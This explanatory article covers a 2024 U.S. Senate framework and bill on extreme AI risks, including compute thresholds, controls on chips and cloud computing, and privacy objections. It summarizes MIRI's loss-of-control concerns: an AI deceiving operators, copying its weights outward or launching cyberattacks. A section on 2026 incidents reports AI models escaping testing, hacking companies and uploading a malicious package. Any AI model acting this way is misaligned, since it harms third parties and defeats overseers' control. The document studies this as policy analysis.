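# The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework on extreme AI risks

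## How four senators came to propose federal oversight of advanced AI

On April 16, 2024, U.S. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a short outline for federal oversight of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. They attached the outline, titled "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks", to a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024). It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would have required companies to notify the government before training such a model, build in safeguards against those threats, and get a license before releasing it. In December 2024, they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned the outline into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (S.5616), which expired without a vote.

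The framework was never a bill or a law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, mistakenly lists it as "enacted" on the day it appeared (*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024).

### Frontier models and the fear of AI-assisted weapons

These models are general-purpose systems like the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialized chips to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The most advanced models are called *frontier models*.

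*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Growth in compute has been one of the main drivers of progress, along with better algorithms and larger datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute is also a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The four senators set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

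AI raises a worry about weapons because making them has usually taken many skilled people. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the record of a September 2023 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, includes some of the history from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed roughly 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained experts. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons with only a handful of trained staff. It completed many of the steps but failed. If an AI model can do the work of some of the missing experts, a similar group might get further.

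Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, explained at the same hearing why biology worried him most. Someone who knows how to make a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material. Starting a pandemic requires no comparable material because human cells manufacture the pathogen, so technical knowledge is the main barrier. Alstott testified that existing AI could already help with a biological attack. He also said that RAND was still running an experiment to measure how much it helped, by comparing teams with and without AI, and he declined to discuss interim results.

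Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that chatbots changed much. He told the senators that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved priority. Alstott also wanted that screening, the only biosecurity measure on which the two agreed, but the framework left it out.

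The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, found increasing and emerging concerns about the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

### The hearing of September 2023

The Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight held the hearing on September 19, 2023. Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, chaired it. Romney, a Republican from Utah who was already due to retire, was the ranking member, or senior senator from the minority party.

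Romney was already alarmed about AI before the subcommittee's hearing. At an event in Utah the month before, he said he had been told in a briefing that about 100 scientists in the world could recreate the smallpox pathogen, and that with AI a million people would be able to. KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing* quotes the remark, for which he gave no source beyond the briefing. In his opening statement at the hearing, he counted himself among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He then listed remedies he had heard people suggest: an international agreement, a new federal agency, a period of expert testing before release, and control over where the most powerful chips go. He was not sure that an international agreement or control over chips was realistic.

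Alstott proposed safeguards at each stage of a model's development. Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report the clusters to the government and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation on them. Developers of frontier models would protect their models from theft. Independent assessors would examine each model before training, at intervals during training and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and the government could hold back a model that failed.

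Romney replied that he understood about half of what the witnesses had recommended, and that even this might be an overstatement. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to work out the stages Alstott had described and draft a bill around them, saying, "It is just not going to happen." He said a chief executive facing such a problem would first decide whom to put in charge and let that person hire the experts. He asked the witnesses who should be in charge.

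Alstott told him that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, including self-driving cars and medical software, but that no part of the government had clear authority to stop someone from releasing an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. Alstott said Congress could give that authority to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

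Much of this appeared in the framework seven months later. Its provisions fall into hardware, development and deployment, which are Alstott's stages (hardware, training and release) under slightly different names. Three of its four candidates for the overseeing body also match his: Commerce, Energy and a new agency. The senators cited his testimony in their letter, and the one who had said a bill was out of reach went on to lead the effort to write one. The resemblance is close, but neither it nor the citation proves that Alstott drafted the framework, and other people were proposing similar things in 2023.

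Hassan raised two kinds of catastrophe at the hearing. Criminals or terrorists could abuse an AI system, or a system could behave in ways nobody intended, for instance while managing critical infrastructure. The framework covers only misuse and omits the second concern, which people in the field call *loss of control*.

### An executive order supplies the number

On October 30, 2023, six weeks after the hearing, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and directs the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly applicable models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological,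 radiological or nuclear weapons, powering cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of *red-teaming*, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm. Until Commerce set its own criteria, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

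Under these provisions the government could demand information but could not block a release. The four senators adopted the order's main threshold, proposed attaching stronger powers to it, and asked Congress to consider "a permanent framework". President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and The White House (2025) formally notified Congress that March. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Trump's June 2026 order contains some similar tasks, but that order relies on developers to volunteer their models for review.

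### The letter of April 2024

Romney said at the launch that he and his colleagues had spent "the last several months" on the framework. The footnotes of their letter support this, with consultation dates from December 2023 to February 2024.

His three partners worked mainly on defense and intelligence, so it is not surprising that the group treated AI as a weapons problem. Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, chaired the Armed Services Committee. King, an independent from Maine, chaired that committee's strategic forces subcommittee and co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on national cyber defense (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). Moran, a Republican from Kansas, sat on the Intelligence and Commerce committees.

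Romney, Reed, Moran and King addressed the letter to the four senators who ran the Senate's AI working group: Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader; Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico; and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The working group had spent the previous year educating colleagues about AI and was preparing recommendations for legislation. Romney and his co-signers acknowledged the more familiar complaints about AI, such as disinformation, fraud, bias and lost jobs, and left them to other proposals. They asked that any comprehensive plan also guard against catastrophic risks.

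The U.S. Senate letter relies heavily on authority, citing warnings from the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence agencies and the director of the FBI, along with testimony from Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory that a small group working in secret might one day develop a novel weapon with AI. The research it cites is less conclusive. In the most vivid example, a writer got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb, but noted that the first results contained information "broadly available online". The senators acknowledged that a dedicated person could already find much of the material, but wrote that the risk lay in a single tool gathering it for people without expertise. That is a reasonable argument about where the technology was heading, but fairly weak evidence of what AI could do in April 2024. The senators did not present it as such evidence, and they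 aimed the framework at models that did not exist yet.

The senators did not propose a pause in AI development. A developer would have had to notify the government before starting a training run, but would have needed permission only to release the model. If the government refused, the company could not have released that model but could have gone on training others. Alstott had gone further than the senators, wanting the government to be able to block an unsafe model's further development as well as its release.

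Moran said the letter was meant to begin a discussion, and KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* noted that it contained few specifics. The senators invited the public to send comments to Romney's office by May 17. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied on the last day. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the effort and asked the senators to cover loss of control, since an AI system that its makers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

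### Whether it was the first

A press release from Senator Jack Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presents the proposal as the first congressional framework "to deal exclusively with the extreme risks" of future advanced AI. The claim to be first depends on the word "exclusively," because two other senators had already proposed licensing AI developers.

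Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a one-page outline for AI legislation in September 2023. The document's file name is dated September 7, and Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates the announcement to September 8. Some later press coverage incorrectly says August. The outline from Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, companies would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting.

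Besides licensing, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, along with export controls on advanced models and chips, disclosure of training data, labels on deepfakes and limits on AI products for children. Their outline was therefore broader than the April 2024 framework in nearly every respect, and it applied to models already on the market. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" in his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023).

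Both claims can be true because one concerns a broad proposal and the other a narrow one. Romney's group seems to have been the first in the Senate to build a proposal only around catastrophic misuse, though others there had already proposed a federal license for advanced AI. MIRI, which had no reason to play the framework down, more cautiously called it "one of the first" legislative efforts of its kind.

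### The working group's roadmap

The working group published its recommendations on May 15, 2024, two days before the deadline for comments on the framework. The 31-page report followed nine forums with outside experts (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). The group's most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense.

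The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote little about extreme risks in its roadmap. It listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the dangers in the introduction without elaborating. It supported funding to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might worsen, and it acknowledged that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. It only encouraged Senate committees to work out when it would be warranted to require *pre-deployment review*, the examination of a model before its release. The group did not propose licensing or mention the framework in the roadmap.

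Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* reported that the roadmap mentioned existential risks just once. The word "existential" does appear only once, in a summary of the forum on AI risks, though "doomsday scenarios" appears twice. According to the working group, participants in that forum differed widely over how much to worry. Some companies were also lobbying against this kind of oversight. IBM told reporters that the country did not need a licensing regime and that courts should instead hold developers and users liable for harm. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for rules on catastrophic risk, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination".

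Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass in 2024 "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. The four senators still later wrote a bill, and Senator Maggie Hassan, who had chaired the 2023 hearing, joined as its fifth sponsor, according to her office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

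## Which models and which dangers were covered

Romney, Reed, Moran and King wanted to cover only the most advanced AI models. According to the text in AGORA, a model had to meet two conditions. It had to be trained using more than 10^26 operations, and it had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A very large model that could only generate video would probably not have been covered, nor would a chatbot trained with less compute, even if its answers were dangerous.

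The U.S. Senate bill S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, kept this structure but changed several details.

| | Framework (April 2024) | S.5616 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| General-purpose models | Yes | Yes |
| Specialized models | Intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development | Designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities |
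| Access | No condition | Accessible to users in the United States |
| Listed risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Changes to the threshold | Regular reevaluation, by an unnamed body | The Commerce Secretary recommends, Congress decides |

Adding radiological threats closed a small gap, because the framework's list had no obvious place for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and causes no nuclear explosion. The senators' letter in April had nonetheless used one as its most vivid example.

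The bill's new wording on specialized models is broader, since a program that predicts the shapes of proteins produces "outputs relating to biology" even if nobody intends it for bioengineering. The change was smaller than it looks, though, because such a program would still have needed 10^26 operations to be covered, and scientific models usually use far fewer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, searched for models above a tenth of that level and found none in biology. The senators also dropped the executive order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which is odd for a proposal so concerned with pathogens.

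The condition about American users covered foreign models that people in the United States could use, and excluded any model that an American company offered only abroad. It is also slightly circular, because the bill's main control is a review before release, and a model that nobody outside the company can use yet is hardly "accessible to users". A court would probably have included models that a developer was about to offer, since otherwise there would have been nothing to review. A model that a company kept for its own staff is a harder case because the bill does not define "users".

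The bill defined "developer" broadly enough to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, or gives an existing model some extra training, so a small firm adapting a very large open model would have counted. The bill had no exemption for small companies, although its opening section included a warning against barring new entrants. By contrast, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models that also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, has a separate category for "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology.

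S.5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do in the listed fields. The clause was headed "Alternate definition", but only Congress could have changed the definition, by passing another law. The executive order had been more flexible, since it let Commerce set its own criteria. A fixed definition lets companies know whether they are covered and prevents an agency from expanding its own authority, but it works badly if the number goes out of date quickly.

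### What 10^26 operations amounts to

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

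Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^26, just over. Users would struggle to tell the two models apart, but only the second would have been a frontier model under the senators' definition.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At six operations per parameter per token, that means about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion for a model of that size to exceed the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations.

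The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. S.5616 refers to the "total quantity" of compute, so reinforcement learning presumably counts. The bill does not settle whether to include compute used for abandoned runs or for having one model write training data for another, which could have mattered to a developer close to the threshold.

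Outsiders can only estimate most of these totals. When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so with an error of that size, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. A regulator would have had to rely on the developer's figures or demand the records behind them.

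### How many models are over the line

When the senators published the framework, no known model exceeded 10^26 operations. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first in Epoch's data to do so. Epoch estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok 4, the largest known training run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may also exceed 10^26. Epoch estimates 1.5 × 10^26 but calls this speculative and thinks the true figure probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

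Nobody outside the companies has a full count of models above the threshold for December 2026. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed. These figures count a base model and its later variants as one model and exclude models that companies never announce.

The real number may be near the bottom of that range. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, some of them much less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on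 the online forum LessWrong. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may exceed the threshold more often. Still, a bill meant for the most advanced models would have missed most of one leading developer's new models two years later.

Training compute can also overstate a model's capability. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

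### How quickly the threshold erodes

In its reply to the framework, MIRI (2024) told Romney's office that it expected the compute threshold would have to come down over time, because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to update the threshold quickly, which S.5616 did not grant.

There are 32 months between April 2024 and December 2026, enough time for four halvings:

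10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24

If MIRI's rate held, the compute needed to match a given model would fall to an eighth every two years, the interval between the Commerce Secretary's recommendations. A developer could then now match a model trained with 10^26 operations in early 2024 by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens.

MIRI took the rate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all measuring how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or another standard collection. They fitted an equation in which errors fall with model size, training data and time, with the effect of time standing for better algorithms. They estimated a halving time of about eight months, but the data were noisy and the 95% confidence interval ran from about five to 14 months.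 Over 32 months, that range gives about 1 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 operations.

Later research casts doubt on extending the rate past 2023. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attribute 72% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They attribute most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers had made both changes before April 2024. If progress comes in rare jumps, "eight months" is an average over a period that happened to contain two of them, and progress between jumps is slower.

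But Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, excluding fine-tuning, step-by-step reasoning and other later additions, which can greatly improve a model's performance at programming and mathematics. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers. At MIRI's rate, a tenfold fall takes about 27 months, so one starting in April 2024 would end in early July 2026. The close match with the date of Anthropic's recommendation is partly luck, since 10^25 is the next round number down. The exact rate remains uncertain, but the evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to argue that 10^26 still marks the frontier.

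Dangerous skills also spread quickly from one developer to others. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A rule that covers only the first model with a dangerous skill would not delay the danger for long if later models with the same skill stay under the compute threshold.

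Lowering the threshold would cover more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects more than 200 above 10^26 by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers or raise their thresholds. MIRI's and Epoch's positions are compatible, because a threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as the industry spends more on training, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. The framework's language about "only the most advanced" models suggests the first purpose. S.5616 leaned toward the second, since it tied the Secretary's recommendations to what models could do in the listed fields.

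MIRI hoped that thresholds based directly on capabilities would eventually replace compute thresholds, but acknowledged that this was not yet possible. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss skills that matter for the listed risks.

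### Misuse and loss of control

MIRI mainly objected that the framework covered only misuse and left out loss of control, which MIRI called "risks from model autonomy". Developers do not understand how their models work well enough to predict how they will behave in new situations. MIRI's example was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft had not intended it to. The harm was minor because the system could do little besides talk. MIRI argued that the same kind of failure would do far more damage in a system that can act on its own. Such a system might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, deceive the people in charge of it, or copy its weights to a computer outside the developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic had already included risks of this kind in their safety policies.

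The type of danger affects when to test. Someone who wants to misuse a model usually needs access to it, so a check before release makes sense. A model that misbehaves on its own can do so during training or while the company is using it internally. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations throughout development as well as before release. It also wanted security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen.

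MIRI had two further criticisms. It warned that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the fine-tuning that developers often use to make it refuse dangerous requests, so it said regulators should treat a model with public weights as if it had no such protection. MIRI also wanted outside auditors, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

The bill, introduced seven months later, still treated AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Its findings mention "bad actors", terrorists and hostile states. It barred the government from requiring companies to use its pre-release evaluation to test for anything beyond the listed risks, so the government could not require a general test for loss of control. The closest provision was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", due within three years and then at least every two years.

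One provision of S.5616 was partly in line with MIRI's position. It called for mandatory standards for red-teaming *during* development and training. The bill's definition of red-teaming included searching for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" if they related to a listed risk. Officials could probably have used this to make developers check whether a model would hack into computers without permission, but they could not have used it to make them check whether a model would deceive its operators in ways unrelated to weapons or hacking.

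### The case for a short list

The senators had good reasons to keep the list short in 2024. Two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent sponsored S.5616, and members of both parties can agree more easily on keeping biological weapons from terrorists than on what counts as AI bias or disinformation. The listed fields also matched expertise the government already had, such as nuclear weapons at the Department of Energy and hacking at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

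The burden would have been light at first, because no known models were above the threshold in 2024 and only a handful were in 2025. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case for SB 53, praising its clear scope and its focus on demonstrated risks over hypothetical ones. That praise fits the senators' proposal less well, because a pandemic started with an AI's help was a hypothetical risk.

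The best argument for leaving out loss of control is probably that it is hard to measure. Under the bill, officials would have assessed how much a model added to baseline risk, meaning the risk from what people could do without a frontier model. Researchers can measure this by comparing teams with and without AI, as RAND was doing in 2023. MIRI admitted that a test for autonomy is much harder. The evaluator has to find out everything a model might do, and no established method could show that a search had been thorough enough. A license that depended on such a test might have stopped every release or become a formality. But this difficulty justifies leaving loss of control out of a pass-or-fail test, not out of the law. The senators could have required companies to monitor their models and report dangerous behavior even without a reliable test.

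### The break-ins of 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped from testing in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it.

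The Hugging Face incident was a break-in to a company's computers, which clearly belongs in S.5616's cyber category, but the bill's compute threshold probably would have excluded it. According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. S.5616 used the same threshold, so if McCandlish is right, the model involved was too small for the bill to cover.

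Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September 2026. The models had been working on cybersecurity exercises that testers told them were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, without trying to hide their actions.

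Mythos 5 may well have been large enough for the bill to cover. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that McCandlish's statement is consistent with the Mythos models being above 10^26 and some of the smaller Opus models being below it. Nesov is an outsider, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. It is no clearer whether the Meta and Google models that hacked other companies were large enough. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Both companies confirmed the break-ins.

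Even for a model above the threshold, the review before release was poorly suited to preventing break-ins during testing. It would have started only when a developer sought to give people outside the company access, which could be too late if the break-in happened in internal testing. If the model had already gone through review, officials would have checked its safeguards against producing dangerous outputs, but those mostly stop users from getting help with an attack. In Anthropic's exercises, the testers intended the models to attack but the targets turned out to be real.

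The bill's cybersecurity standards would not have filled the gap, because they were meant to protect model weights and other sensitive information. Officials could instead have used the red-teaming standards to require developers of covered models to test whether a model stops when it finds signs that a supposedly simulated target is real. It is unclear whether they would have thought of this before the summer of 2026.

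## Controls on chips, cloud computing and model development

A developer needs to buy or rent thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and the senators wanted oversight to start at that stage. Under the framework in the U.S. Senate letter, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have had to report large purchases and heavy use to the overseeing body. They would also have had to vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The senators suggested using the threshold in Biden's executive order to define "large".

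S.5616, a U.S. Senate bill, dropped the reports of large purchases but kept the vetting of customers. *Know-your-customer rules* require a seller to verify a customer's identity. The bill would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce one year to write such rules for sellers of listed chips and for cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks over the internet. Both would have had to collect and keep a foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the customer. They would also have had to report any customer or transaction that could pose a national security risk. The rules would not have required them to report an order for 20,000 chips unless it raised such a concern.

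The bill identified the chips by their export control numbers. Two of the numbers cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and two older ones cover other high-performance electronics and computers. Commerce revises these categories by regulation, so the list could probably have kept up with new chips without another act of Congress, unlike the 10^26 threshold for models.

The rules applied to rentals of any size. A Brazilian renting one small server for a website would have faced the same basic checks as a company in Dubai renting 50,000 chips, unless the Under Secretary found a way to ease the checks for small customers.

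The definition of a foreign person left a larger gap, which made the rules better suited to catching careless foreign buyers than determined states or domestic terrorists. The bill counted anyone in the United States, and any company organized under American law, as a U.S. person. A Chinese company could have rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary, and the bill would not have required the cloud provider to ask who owned the subsidiary. An American group with the aims of Aum Shinrikyo would also have avoided the checks.

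S.5616 also left "beneficial ownership" undefined. A rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 defined a beneficial owner as anyone who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it, according to the National Law Review. Under that test, a company owned equally by five partners, none with substantial control, would have no beneficial owner.

### The privacy objection

The federal government began planning identity checks for cloud customers more than three years before the framework appeared. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order extended the checks to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report foreigners training large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) then proposed a rule to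 carry out both orders. Comments were due on April 29, less than two weeks after the framework appeared, so the main objections were public long before the senators introduced their bill.

A cloud provider has to check every customer to find the foreign ones. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers from using American servers but worried about the documents providers would collect. CDT (2024) pointed out that foreign visitors can get a driver's license, so a license does not prove citizenship or permanent residence. Providers would tend to ask for passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates instead, and many would keep copies to show auditors. CDT was particularly concerned about journalists and dissidents, and asked Commerce to make providers destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

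The proposed rule required providers to keep foreign customers' names, payment details and internet addresses for two years after an account closed or was last active. CDT thought this was disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, and warned that the stored data would attract hackers. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that works on privacy and free expression, was also concerned about governments demanding the data. GNI (2024) said the rule could harm civil society groups around the world.

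CDT also argued that an agency could not override the Stored Communications Act of 1986 by regulation. Under the act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud provider hand over customer records. Commerce wanted providers to report some of the same records automatically when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential uses in hacking.

This objection is weaker against S.5616, because Congress can change its own laws. But the bill did not mention the 1986 act, and a provider that found a suspicious customer might not have known which of the two laws to follow. Legislators were still concerned about this uncertainty in June 2026, when Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced a bill that would require cloud providers to verify their users. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer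 Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) describes "extraordinary legal risks" that discourage providers from disclosing customer records to the government.

The worry about passports may also be less serious for S.5616. The bill counted anyone in the United States as a U.S. person, so evidence of location might have been enough for most American customers. But that evidence is easy to fake. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) warned that attackers would get around identity checks by disguising their internet addresses, stealing identities or taking over other people's accounts. CCIA represents technology companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but it also cited a presidential advisory committee's warning that such rules could expand the market for stolen identities.

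The bill addressed privacy in a single clause, which required the Under Secretary's standards to include "privacy protections for personally identifiable information and proprietary information provided by customers". The Under Secretary would have decided how strict those protections were. The next clause required providers to retain the information they collected but did not specify for how long. The bill did not include the requirement CDT had wanted that providers destroy identity documents, and it did not limit what the government could do with the records it received.

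The International Center for Law & Economics argued for identity checks in its own comments, saying that providers left alone may check too little because they may not bear the full social cost of anonymous accounts. That is a good reason to check someone renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to collect data on people renting a single server. The size cutoff the senators had suggested in April would have removed most of the privacy problem, because few private individuals rent thousands of chips.

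### Chip and cloud rules in late 2026

A new export rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on November 19, 2026. The bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so foreign data centers could rent advanced American chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too. The rule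 calls for "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Cloud providers apparently still have no general duty to identify their customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected Commerce to finish its customer-identification rule by the end of that year, but Moolenaar and Gottheimer were still trying to create such a duty in June 2026.

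The cutoff in the November rule is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, this gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17

That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train the kind of frontier model the senators had in mind.

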